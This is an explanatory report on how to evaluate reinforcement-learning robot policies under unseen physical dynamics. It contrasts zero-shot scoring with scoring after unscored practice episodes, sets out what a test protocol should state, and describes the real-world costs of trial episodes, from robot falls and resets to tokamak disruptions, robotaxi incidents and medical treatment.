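# Evaluating transfer to unseen dynamics with and without trial rollouts

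## Unseen dynamics and the two uses of a rollout

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to control something by letting it act, observe the result and receive a numerical reward. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Engineers usually train robot policies in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and then deploy them where the physics is different, for example because the robot has picked up a load, the floor is wet or a motor has worn. An evaluation of transfer to unseen dynamics measures how well a policy performs under physical conditions absent from its training.

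A two-legged robot that learned to walk at its normal weight on ordinary floors may later have to carry a heavy load across a slippery one. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the load and the slippery floor separately on a real robot. The robot weighs about 19 kg and stands on point feet, and its simulated training covered extra loads of up to 3 kg and friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.2. They mounted 15 kg on its torso in one test and had it walk over an oil-coated plastic sheet in the other. The policy failed all five runs in each test.

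### States, actions and returns

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its parts are these:

- The state s is the situation at one moment: joint angles, velocities, the tilt of the body.
- The action a is what the agent does next, here a command to the motors.
- The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. "Dynamics" is another word for it. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle these probabilities, whatever happened earlier.
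- The reward r is a number that the agent receives at each step. A walking robot typically earns reward for keeping to the commanded speed and loses some for tilting or wasting effort.
- The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

An episode, or rollout, is one run of the policy from a starting state to an end, such as a fall or a time limit. Its return is the sum of its rewards, G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two episodes of the same policy on the same floor can have different returns because the starting pose and motor noise vary. An evaluator wants to know the expected return J(π), which is the average return over this randomness. Robot studies often report a success rate instead, the share of episodes without a fall, and the same reasoning applies to it.

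### The context

An ordinary MDP has one transition function, so it cannot represent a robot that is sometimes loaded and sometimes not. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) adds a context c, a static parameter that selects one MDP from a family sharing the same states and actions. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or location, none of which the site can observe directly. For the robot, c is a pair of numbers, the load and the floor's friction, and the transition function becomes P_c(s′ | s, a). The same motor command in the same pose then has a different distribution of outcomes when the robot carries 15 kg than when it is unloaded.

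In the original definition, the context may also change the reward and the starting states. Work on unseen dynamics usually narrows this definition. For instance, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) lets P_c vary but keeps one reward function for every context, so that the task stays the same while the physics changes. The score to estimate is then the expected return in each test context, averaged over the test contexts.

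The formal definition also keeps the context fixed during an episode. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) require the probability of moving from one context to another mid-episode to be zero. On a real robot, the context can change mid-episode. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot whose torso mass doubles from 5.6 to 11.2 kg three seconds into the walk. A score from that test also reflects how quickly the policy reacts to the change, which a test with a constant load doesn't measure.

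Changes in dynamics are easy to confuse with other changes that also lower the score. Repainting the floor changes what a robot's camera records but not its footing. Ordering the robot to walk backwards changes which behaviour earns reward, but each motor command has the same effect. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with three states. At first, action a0 leads to state S1, which gives a reward of 10. In one variant, a0 leads instead to S2, which gives a reward of 1, and the reward for S1 stays at 10. In another, a0 still leads to S1, but the reward there falls to 1. An agent that keeps choosing a0 sees its reward drop from 10 to 1 in both variants, so an evaluator can distinguish them by the next state but not by the return.

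Benchmarks often mix these changes. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 19 varied the dynamics, and only one of those varied nothing else. In the other 18, a poor score may be unrelated to the change in dynamics.

### Why a policy tuned to one context fails in another

A policy that takes only the state as input outputs the same action in a given state, whatever the load. This is harmless if the best action doesn't depend on the load either. Benjamins and colleagues prove that for any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both, or there is at least one conflict state, which the agent can reach in both contexts and in which the best action differs. The loaded robot reaches such states at every stride. At a given knee angle and speed, a push that suits the unloaded robot is too weak to hold up another 15 kg. The same push may be too strong on oil.

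Dai and colleagues saw both failures when they repeated their tests in a simulator. Under the load, the original policy did not produce enough torque to hold the body up, and the robot collapsed backward soon after the start. On the slippery floor, it drove its feet into the ground too hard, slipped, and fell in roughly half of the test segments. A policy adapted to the load carried it on the same simulated robot with slightly less torque, so the hardware was capable of the task. In Yang and colleagues' tests of a four-legged robot at three times its normal body mass, a plain policy succeeded in 0% of runs across five kinds of terrain, including the flat ground it was trained on.

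Policies also fail in much simpler systems. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on Pendulum, a standard task of swinging a rod upright, and then multiplied one setting at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing gravity or the rod's length hurt performance a lot, while changing the starting angle or speed, which doesn't affect the dynamics, hurt it little. Some of these settings also lower the best return that any agent could reach, so the policy accounts for only part of the drop. To address this, the researchers drew 64 pole lengths for CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and compared one agent trained on all of them with 64 specialists trained on one length each. The general agent completed around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists, whose results showed that the pole lengths were manageable.

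How much performance a single policy must give up depends on the contexts. Benad and colleagues call contexts overlapping when one policy that ignores them can do well in all of them, and they include ordinary variation in mass or gravity. In their opposite case, a robot's motors may be wired in reverse, and every fixed rule without memory does badly in at least one context. How widely the contexts vary also matters, at least in practice. When Dai and colleagues used domain randomization (training across many simulated physical settings) with loads of up to 20 kg, the resulting policy made the robot walk on its knees, which they counted as failure. They tested only one training recipe, so a better single policy may exist.

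### An environment that is partly hidden

A robot seldom knows its load and the friction underfoot, so it usually can't look up the right behaviour. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) describes a legged robot that crosses tiles, gravel or ice without measuring the friction coefficient, and must infer the surface from the results of its own movements.

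This is formally a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent's observations may leave out part of the state. The full state here is the pair (s, c), and the agent sees only s, so the problem remains even with perfect joint sensors. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that training on a limited number of conditions and testing on new ones is enough to turn even a fully observed MDP into a POMDP, because the agent remains uncertain about which environment it is in. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats contextual MDPs as a subclass of POMDPs.

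In a POMDP the past becomes useful. Each transition is evidence about the context, and Bayes' rule says how to weigh it:

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) · P_c(s_1 | s_0, a_0) · P_c(s_2 | s_1, a_1) · …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foot slips on 10% of steps on a dry floor and on 60% of steps on an oily one, and that both floors are equally likely beforehand. One slip raises the probability of oil from 50% to 86%. A second raises it to 97%. Few practical agents do this sum explicitly, but a policy with memory, or one fed by a context encoder (a network that estimates the context from recent transitions), can learn to do something similar. How much there is to gain varies, since the current state sometimes gives the context away by itself, as Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*

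A robot can get this evidence only by acting, and the second slip, which would make the evidence conclusive, may also end the episode. If that episode is scored, the fall lowers the agent's score even though the agent learned from it. An agent that is allowed to fall and start again, keeping what it learned, has a large advantage, so the two cases should get different kinds of score.

### Trial episodes and measurement episodes

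A rollout in the test environment can therefore serve two purposes. In a trial episode, the agent gathers evidence about the load and the floor and keeps it for later episodes, and the return does not count. In a measurement episode, the evaluator uses the return to assess the agent, which carries nothing into the next run. The difference lies in what the agent retains after the reset between episodes. If updated network weights, memory contents, stored transitions or an estimate of the robot's mass carry over, the agent is adapting, even if the evaluator repeated the episode only to get a more reliable average.

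Research on meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to learn new tasks quickly, has long separated practice from scoring. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) allow the first K episodes of an agent's H-episode lifetime to go unscored. They also point out that this changes what the agent should learn to do, because it can take risks in those episodes without lowering its score. A robot might skid on purpose during unscored episodes to test the floor's grip, but it should move carefully if it is scored from its first step.

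A zero-shot evaluation can use many test rollouts, as long as the policy doesn't use earlier rollouts to improve on later ones. Kirk and colleagues define the zero-shot objective as the expected return within a single episode, with no earlier training in the test environment and no data from it. The agent may still adapt within that episode. Estimating the expected return takes many episodes. Benad and colleagues call their evaluation zero-shot and average ten rollouts in each of 20 contexts per set. Benjamins and colleagues also used ten test episodes for each Pendulum setting. The quadruped study ran 1,024 independently started rollouts for each of 25 combinations of payload and terrain, or 25,600 per policy. It is still zero-shot because the policy carries nothing over from one rollout to the next.

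Dai and colleagues, by contrast, spent about 30 minutes of robot time in each condition collecting data with 20 different policies. They fitted a model of the changed dynamics to those data and retrained the walking policy inside the model. They then tested the retrained policy five times per condition, and it completed four runs under the load and all five on the oil. Although five runs is far fewer than 1,024, this is the evaluation that allowed practice, so the number of rollouts alone doesn't show which protocol was used.

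Even a careful design can accidentally mix the two uses of a rollout. The agents that Benad and colleagues study estimate the context from a sliding window of recent transitions. If an evaluation script ran such an agent ten times in one context without clearing the window at each reset, nine of the ten runs would begin with evidence about the dynamics. The published average would then combine one first episode with nine later ones. The word "trial" adds to the confusion because Beck and colleagues use it for a whole lifetime, while Dai and colleagues use it for their scored runs, which this report calls measurement episodes.

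Anyone evaluating the loaded robot has to decide how much contact with the test environment to allow before scoring begins, and how to state that allowance so that others can repeat the test. This requires knowing what resources a practice episode uses on a real machine and when the later gain justifies them, as well as which methods can use practice and what each needs from the test environment. The evaluator also needs to know which loads and floors call for adaptation, so that the test can reveal a difference, and how many measurement episodes a reliable first-episode score requires. Finally, the evaluator needs to consider whether a different allowance would have put another method first, and which protocol resembles the way the robot will be used in service.

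## Stating how much contact with the test environment is allowed

Stating the allowance mostly means giving K, the number of unscored episodes, and H, the total number of episodes in a lifetime. A lifetime is all the episodes an agent has in one test environment while it keeps what it has learned. Beck and colleagues give a formula that includes both numbers. Meta-reinforcement learning uses it as a training goal, but it also defines a test score.

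### From one episode to a lifetime

For a fixed policy in one context, the quantity to estimate is the expected return E[G(τ)], where τ is the trajectory, the record of states, actions and rewards in one episode. An agent that learns in the test environment may run a different policy in every episode, so there is no single policy to score. Beck and colleagues score the learning procedure instead. They write it as a function f_θ, which takes all the data the agent has gathered in this environment and returns the parameters of the policy to run next. The symbol θ stands for everything that training settled beforehand, such as the weights of a network. A lifetime then goes like this:

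1. With no data yet, f_θ returns a starting policy. The agent runs it for episode 0 and records the trajectory τ_0.
2. Given τ_0, f_θ returns a revised policy, which the agent runs for episode 1.
3. Given τ_0 and τ_1, f_θ revises the policy again, and so on until the agent has run H episodes.

Some procedures also revise the policy at every step within an episode. A robust policy fits the scheme too, since its f_θ returns the same policy whatever the data.

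The score leaves out the first K returns, adds up the rest, and averages over chance and over contexts:

J(θ) = E_c E_D [ G(τ_K) + G(τ_{K+1}) + … + G(τ_{H−1}) ]

Here D is the set of all trajectories from one lifetime. The inner average, E_D, covers the randomness in the starting states, the physics and the agent's choices. The outer average, E_c, covers the contexts, which come from the training distribution during training and from the test set during evaluation. Beck and colleagues average over whole MDPs instead, because their tasks may also differ in reward. G is the return of one episode, and discounting restarts with each episode.

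Beck and colleagues number episodes from 0 and define K as the index of the first episode whose return counts, so K = 2 leaves episodes 0 and 1 unscored. The last episode is number H − 1, so the sum contains H − K returns. Taken literally, their definition of D runs from episode 0 to episode H, which makes H + 1 episodes, but their drawing of a lifetime with H = 2 has only two. Their account of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) also has two episodes with H = 2 and K = 1, since MAML in its simplest form uses one episode to update a policy and another to score the update.

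Three choices of K and H cover most published tests:

- K = 0 and H = 1 scores the first episode alone. This is zero-shot evaluation.
- K = 0 and H = n scores the total over the first n episodes, mistakes included. This is cumulative scoring.
- K = k and H = k + 1 gives the agent k free episodes and scores only the next one. This is scoring after practice.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents the second and third choices as the two standard ways to evaluate a meta-learning agent. They can also be mixed. For example, K = 2 and H = 5 means two practice episodes followed by three scored ones.

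Researchers also call K the "shot", so readers can easily misread K = 0 as a zero-shot test even when H is greater than 1. A total over six episodes has K = 0, but the last five returns may benefit from what the agent learned in earlier episodes. The score excludes this benefit only when K = 0 and H = 1.

### A robust agent and an exploring agent

The choice of K and H can determine which method wins. Suppose a robust agent earns 70 in every episode, while an exploring agent earns 20 in its first episode, which it spends testing the floor, then 60 in the second and 90 in each one after that.

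| Scoring | K | H | Robust agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 0 | 1 | 70 | 20 |
| Total over five episodes | 0 | 5 | 350 | 350 |
| Total over six episodes | 0 | 6 | 420 | 440 |
| After one free trial | 1 | 2 | 70 | 60 |
| After two free trials | 2 | 3 | 70 | 90 |

The explorer falls 50 points behind in the first episode and another 10 in the second. It then gains 20 points on the other agent in each episode, so it draws level in the fifth and leads from the sixth. If the first episode is a free trial, the explorer still loses the second, but it would lead by 150 to 140 if the second and third episodes both counted. Neither agent's behavior changes between rows of the table.

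Discounting can change the result again. Beck and colleagues describe RL², a method whose network keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Its training objective has K = 0 but discounts rewards across the whole lifetime, without restarting at each episode. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 100 steps, each episode counts about 37% as much as the one before. Under this weighting, the robust agent above scores about 110 points over an endless lifetime and the explorer about 61, so the explorer never catches up. An evaluator who reports a cumulative score should either say where the discounting restarts or not discount at all.

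### Why free practice encourages risk

An agent's actions in its first episode affect the sum in two ways. They change the return of that episode and the data that f_θ receives for later ones. When K is at least 1, the score excludes the first episode's return, so early behaviour matters only for the information it produces. In the example, the explorer gives up 60 points to gain information under cumulative scoring, but none when it has two free trials first. With the free trials, it would still win by 90 to 70 if it had earned zero in both.

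This is why free practice encourages risks such as the deliberate skid described earlier. Beck and colleagues add that these risks make training more wasteful, because some of them go wrong. The formula also leaves out harm such as a broken leg.

This limits what an evaluator can learn by rescoring old results. A table of returns for each episode lets a reader compute the score for any K and H, as in the example, but the agents still behave as they learned to under their own training objective. An agent trained with two free episodes may skid in the first episode even when the test counts it. The low first score is accurate for that agent, but the same architecture trained with K = 0 and H = 1 might do better. A careful report therefore gives the K and H used in training as well as those used in the test.

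### What researchers call zero-shot

Tests labeled "zero-shot" allow very different amounts of contact with the test environment. A fixed policy with no memory has the least contact. It receives no data from the test environment before the scored episode, and nothing that happens during the episode changes its rule for choosing actions.

An early definition already allowed somewhat more contact. *ADAPT* (Harrison, Garg and colleagues, 2017) defined zero-shot transfer as training on a system with different dynamics and then measuring the average initial return in the target environment, without training there. The aim was to avoid fine-tuning on a physical robot, which may behave unsafely while it learns. The method runs the trained policy in a simulator to plan a path. In the target environment, a second controller measures how far the system has drifted from that path and repeatedly computes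 actions to bring it back. The policy's weights stay fixed, but the behaviour responds to what happens during the episode. The controller needs a rough model of the dynamics, and Harrison and colleagues mention that it could come from data gathered on the target system in advance. Using such data would add practice data to a test that is meant to exclude it.

Within-episode adaptation, which the single-episode objective of Kirk and colleagues permits, comes next. A detailed current version comes from robot manipulation. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a general vision-language model controls robot arms through a fixed layer of software. Its protocol has three conditions:

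- Nobody explores or practises the target task beforehand, including its other layouts, to develop or select prompts, programs or policies for that task.
- The agent receives no demonstrations at test time.
- Each case runs once, without a reset or a rerun, and its result counts whether it succeeds or fails.

During the episode, the agent may rewrite its programs and try again after a failed grasp, but it must continue from wherever the objects ended up. It doesn't carry its plans, code or memory over to the next case. The test varies tasks and layouts more than physics, but the same conditions would suit a test of unseen dynamics.

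These rules apply to the agent, but developers can also have contact with the test environment. StellarEdge AI improved the software over 13 rounds, using failures across many tasks to decide which tools to add. It tracked success on the same 42 benchmark tasks behind the headline result, and the rate rose from 36.2% at iteration 4 to 57.7% in the final version. The software contains no task-specific code, so this is far from practising each test case, but the developers knew which kinds of failure the benchmark produces. The same frozen software had a 73.2% success rate on a second benchmark, set in unseen kitchens, which is better evidence that the improvements carry over.

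Kirk and colleagues expect that real deployments will often relax the zero-shot rule, for example by giving the agent unlabelled samples from the test environment or a description of its context, or by letting it train online there. A report should mention such a description even though it requires no rollout, because an agent given a description of the 15 kg load has less to learn.

Unlabelled samples are already common in tests called zero-shot. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, describe the ideal as an agent that never interacts with the environment at test time. In their experiments, however, the agent first receives one trajectory, without rewards, that a random policy collected in the test environment. A network estimates the dynamics, such as wind direction, from this history, and the agent then acts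 without further learning. In two environments with 100-step episodes, they varied the length of the history from 50 to 200 steps. Results were poor when the history was shorter than one episode and stopped improving beyond that length. In terms of K and H, this is one trial episode followed by a scored one, though unusually the agent doesn't choose its actions in the trial.

The practice is not new, and the amount of data can be much larger. In *MANGA*, Bharadhwaj, Yamaguchi and Maeda (2019) called a transfer zero-shot if the policy needed no fine-tuning in the target environment. For their learning curves on simulated walking and running robots, they first ran a random policy for 200 episodes in the test environment to estimate its parameters, including mass and friction. They then cited the reward at "episode 0" as the zero-shot result. That was actually the 201st episode in the environment,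 so K was 200. The result supports their claim that the policy worked without retraining, but it isn't comparable to a score from a robot's true first episode.

The field called "zero-shot reinforcement learning" allows the most contact with the test environment. It works with behaviour foundation models, which learn many behaviours from data without rewards and then select one to suit a new reward function. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the problem as a family of MDPs that share their dynamics and differ only in reward. Under this definition, the agent has trained on the same dynamics it is tested on, and "zero-shot" means that it can take on a new goal without fine-tuning or planning. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) go slightly further by estimating a vector for the new task from reward-labelled samples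 and then improving it by gradient ascent at test time. They count this as zero-shot because the network's weights don't change.

To select a behaviour, these models normally need a large set of transitions labelled with the new reward. Grigsby and colleagues say that zero-shot reinforcement learning is, by design, unsuited to zero-shot generalization as researchers typically define it, which requires a good first attempt at a new task with no prior data. Their objection is more to the comparison than to the methods. A labelled dataset may be easy to produce if someone can write the reward as a formula and apply it to old recordings. But such a dataset doesn't help a robot carry a load it has never carried before, unless someone first records data with that load.

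*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a prepared dataset by letting the agent work out the task from its own interaction at test time. Grigsby and colleagues note that this puts such models under the same conditions as meta-reinforcement learning. K and H can then describe both kinds of agent, and a test can compare them directly.

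### What a protocol must state

Because the label can mean so many things, a protocol has to specify how much contact it allows. Besides K and H, it should state the episode length, whether the agent sees rewards, whether its memory persists, who collects the adaptation data, and whether anyone tuned hyperparameters on the test environment.

The evaluator should fix K and H before seeing any results. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, show a learning curve on which performance rises and then deteriorates. A researcher who saves the best policy along the way can report a good result, even though an agent that had to keep learning during deployment would have ended with poor performance. No setting of K and H corresponds to choosing the best episode afterwards. Vandergrift and colleagues count the rewards collected during deployment towards the score by default. They accept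 an unscored initial phase when the application allows it, for instance when an engineer sets up a factory robot and supervises it at first.

K should also count every rollout, including those run in parallel. A simulator can run 100 copies of the slippery floor at once, and an agent that practises in all of them for one episode has had 100 trial episodes. A simulator can also let the agent restart from any state or try several actions from the same state. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that a deployed agent can do none of this, so a simulated test meant to represent deployment should exclude or declare these options.

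Episode length matters because K counts episodes, while the agent learns from individual steps. Five trials of 1,000 steps contain ten times as much evidence as five trials of 100. Length also affects a zero-shot score. If an agent needs 50 steps to recognise the floor, it spends half of a 100-step episode uncertain, but only 5% of a 1,000-step one. A protocol should specify the time limit and what ends an episode early. If the allowance is counted in episodes, a robot that falls after ten steps uses up a whole trial for very little data.

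The statement should cover rewards because many agents take them as input. Beck and colleagues include the previous reward in the agent's observations, since the reward function may be unknown in their general setting. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also feeds the reward to the network that identifies the task. When only the dynamics vary, an agent could in principle do without the reward, and the agent tested by Bobrin and colleagues estimates the dynamics without it. On a real robot, the reward may depend on a measurement that only the laboratory's cameras provide, such as true walking speed, so a policy that relies on the reward during the test may not work outside the laboratory.

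The protocol should specify what the agent's memory retains across resets and when the evaluator clears it. Clearing it after every episode, as a zero-shot test requires, would disable RL². Ten repeats of one context with K = 2 and H = 3 take 30 episodes and give ten scores, and the evaluator has to clear all of the agent's memory after every third episode.

Who collects the adaptation data can matter as much as how much is collected. An agent that gathers its own data has to explore well enough to reveal the context. If a random policy or an expert supplies the data, the test no longer measures that skill. Qian and colleagues explain that an agent trained on fixed datasets learns to identify tasks from data that other policies collected, and its estimates can become unreliable when it has to rely on its own exploration. A test that supplies the data could miss this weakness. Bobrin and colleagues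 acknowledge that the random exploration in their own setup might reveal too little in more complex environments.

Hyperparameter tuning is the easiest kind of contact to overlook because it happens before the official test begins. Hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate or the length of the history a context encoder reads. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings for five episodes each on the oiled floor and keeps the best. The chosen agent may then run with K = 0, but 100 earlier episodes on that floor helped select it. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends naming the training and evaluation environments explicitly and ideally keeping them disjoint.

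Tuning separately for each environment can also hide fragility. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a deep Q-learning agent looked reliable when each environment had its own best settings, but performed very poorly in two environments when all of them shared one setting. A robot that meets an unknown floor can't switch to the settings that suit it, so the shared setting is closer to a zero-shot deployment. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a report should disclose the range of settings searched for each algorithm, the number of validation trials, the metric used to select the winning settings, and whether the final evaluation reuses validation runs. The textbook also recommends giving every algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which need not mean identical settings.

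A table is the clearest way to show how much contact several methods had with the test environment. StellarEdge AI compares eleven systems by whether they explored the task beforehand, refined their approach over repeated trials, or received task-specific code, memories of trials or demonstrations. Its table marks "not reported" separately so that readers don't mistake missing information for a "no".

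A protocol for the loaded robot from the previous section could fit in a few lines:

- Each lifetime has three episodes in one context, with K = 2 and H = 3. Only the third counts.
- An episode lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 control steps, and ends early if the robot falls. An early fall uses up the episode.
- The agent reads the robot's own sensors and receives no reward signal or description of the context.
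- Its memory persists for the three episodes. The operator clears it before the next lifetime, including a repeat of the same context.
- The agent's own policy collects all the practice data.
- The researchers tuned every method in simulation, with the same number of validation runs and loads of up to 3 kg. They ran nothing with the 15 kg load or on the oiled sheet before the test.

To make this a zero-shot test, the evaluator would set K = 0 and H = 1 and clear the memory after every episode.

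## What a trial episode costs in a real environment

The protocol for the loaded robot allows two unscored episodes of 20 seconds each. In a simulator, those 40 seconds take almost no effort. On the real robot, someone has to fix 15 kg to the torso, start the walk, stand by in case the robot falls and check it for damage afterwards. The first policy Dai and colleagues tried under that load failed all five runs, so falls are likely during practice. Many researchers avoid the problem by setting K to zero and scoring the first episode.

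### The argument for scoring the first episode

In *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) measure zero-shot performance because it "may not be practical (nor safe)" to run several rollouts at test time. They work on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data without acting. They cite a Mars rover as a case where exploration is not feasible and medicine as one where it is unsafe. They criticize competing methods that infer the context for needing several episodes in the new environment. Their own agent still adapts during its single episode, so they object to using whole episodes for practice, not to learning from experience.

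Kirk and colleagues argue that current algorithms need too much data, and behave too unsafely while learning, to train from scratch in the real world. Most training therefore happens in simulation or on recorded data, and the policy has to cope with the real environment once deployed. This holds even for a policy that will go on learning, since an operator could not safely deploy one that starts out incompetent. They add that in a high-stakes setting someone will probably verify or audit the policy, at considerable expense, and would have to repeat much of that work after every update. An agent that adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed avoids some of this repeated work, although the inspector then has to consider what the memory might come to hold.

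Neither paper quantifies these costs. Kirk and colleagues expect real deployments to relax the zero-shot rule often, and they see zero-shot methods as a base to which engineers can add domain knowledge and more data. They also acknowledge that improving first-episode performance may make later learning worse. Their argument implies that a competent first episode is necessary, which is a weaker claim than that practice is never worthwhile. How much weaker depends on what trial episodes cost in a given environment.

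### Time and staff

The most detailed records come from *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026), in which a cheap six-motor robot arm, built from 3D-printed parts, moved a cube from a table to a tray and back. For every attempt, software logged the time, the total movement of the joints and the number of times a person stepped in. The policies were frozen, so the arm wasn't learning, but an arm that was learning would need much the same time, movement and human help.

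Over five sessions, the arm made 79 valid attempts in 51 minutes of robot time, or about 39 seconds each. It spent roughly a quarter of that time returning to the starting pose and waiting for the camera software to locate the cube, so each trial takes longer than the episode itself. Of 19 failed attempts to place the cube, 11 ended sooner than a typical success and seven ran close to the 48-second limit. In an earlier ten-minute session, failed attempts took up 56% of the time the policies were running.

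At 39 seconds each, 20 trials would take this arm about 13 minutes, whereas practice on public roads takes months. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, brought its cars to the Detroit area in November 2025 and kept human monitors on board for months before testing without them in October 2026. Detroit is among the first northern cities on Waymo's list, and winter roads change a car's dynamics. Some of the time went to mapping streets and talking to local officials, so not all of the delay was due to practice.

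Real-world trials often also need a human supervisor. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. The California State Assembly reports that 4.192 million of those miles were driverless, so more than half had a person ready to take over. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) describes a "human bottleneck" in which people who correct a learning robot as it moves must stay constantly alert, and their fatigue and cost limit how long the training can run.

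### Resets between episodes

A simulator returns the robot to its starting state instantly. In a laboratory, a person or a second machine has to reset it, and on Mars nobody is there to do so.

Telrandhe and Sharma chose two tasks that undo each other, so that the arm would mostly reset its own scene. A person still had to step in 11 times in 79 attempts, including the times someone set up the cube at the start of a session. In the two sessions where two failures in a row triggered a call for help, a person spent about 150 seconds dealing with cubes knocked out of reach, and 130 seconds of that went to a single repair. An average over a handful of trials could easily miss such an event or make it look typical.

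A careless reset can also spoil the evaluation. When Telrandhe and Sharma ran the placing policy by itself, it succeeded on the first try, but inside the practice loop it failed five times out of five. Each episode in the loop began wherever the last one had ended, while every training demonstration had begun from one fixed pose. Returning the arm to that pose, which takes about five seconds, fixed the problem. If someone had been testing the arm with a heavier cube, they might have blamed the five failures on the weight.

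Resetting a humanoid robot is harder. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists frequent resets, and the labour they require, among the main obstacles to training humanoids in the real world. Laboratories usually hang the robot from a fixed frame, but the frame drags at the robot and restricts the movements it can learn from. Hu and colleagues replaced the frame with a robot arm that supports the humanoid through elastic ropes, detects failures and lifts it back up. This saves labour but requires an industrial arm, a force sensor and a motorised treadmill, even for a humanoid that weighs only 3.4 kg.

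### Wear and breakage

Even a successful trial wears the machine a little. Under the simpler of their two scheduling rules, Telrandhe and Sharma recorded 7,690 degrees of joint movement per success, or about 21 full turns across all the joints. They use this as a stand-in for motor wear but haven't yet checked it against motor current or temperature. They also had to re-seat a link in the arm's wrist after the first two sessions.

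The main risk for a walking robot is falling. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) worked with a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. They argue that collecting even three to five minutes of walking data on unfamiliar ground may be infeasible, because a robot without a suitable gait would keep falling and damage itself badly. An earlier method needed 50 episodes of five to ten seconds. Their method needs no trial episodes because it infers the conditions from the last half-second of movement and adapts in under a second. They give no count of damaged robots, and a low four-legged robot might survive trial episodes on flat ground.

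Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *SafeFall* that one uncontrolled fall can destroy the sensors of a full-size humanoid weighing 30 to 80 kg, ruin its motors and leave it inoperable. The cameras and laser scanners alone are worth thousands of dollars. From hardware experiments, they identified six causes of falls, including a slipping foot and a mismatch between the robot's real dynamics and those it trained on. An evaluator who tests unseen dynamics creates these conditions on purpose. The damage also depends heavily on how the robot lands. Meng and colleagues train protective falling with a score that weights a blow to the head or hands 2,000 times as heavily as the same blow to the torso.

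Trials can be cheaper and safer with a small robot, though. The small humanoid that Hu and colleagues used costs less than $6,000, and they chose it partly because it could practise unattended without risk of damaging itself or its surroundings.

Failed episodes are most expensive in fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Operators run it in separate pulses, or shots, which correspond to episodes. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) explains that operators fear disruptions, in which the plasma escapes its confinement and releases its energy into the walls within milliseconds. About 3–4% of routine shots at JET, a large European tokamak, ended in a disruption. In ITER, the much larger international tokamak that will follow it, a disruption could permanently damage the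 inner wall, the magnets and the supporting structure.

*Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) describes a "disruption budget" based on how many disruptions the machine's components can take before metal fatigue, mechanical stress or wall erosion wears them out. A practice shot that ends in a disruption uses up part of this budget, which shortens the machine's life for everyone who uses it later.

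### Harm to people

On public roads, people who never agreed to take part in a trial bear some of its risk. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, 2026. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone incidents. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways.

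Waymo had already tried to fix the fault. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a recall of nearly 3,900 cars in June, after similar incidents in the spring. The regulator noted that the November incidents happened despite corrective measures, and this evidence that the fix was inadequate came from a road where people were working.

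These cars were in commercial service, not in trial episodes, and a construction zone changes the scene and the traffic rules more than the physics. A flooded street does change the physics, and CBS News also reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into floodwater. A car could learn how it handles in water by driving through it several times, but nobody would accept that with a passenger on board.

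Medicine is the starkest example Ball and colleagues give. For a policy that chooses drug doses, the dynamics are how the patient responds, and the hidden context might include how fast the patient's body clears the drug. A trial episode would be a course of treatment that doesn't count towards the policy's score but still affects the patient's health.

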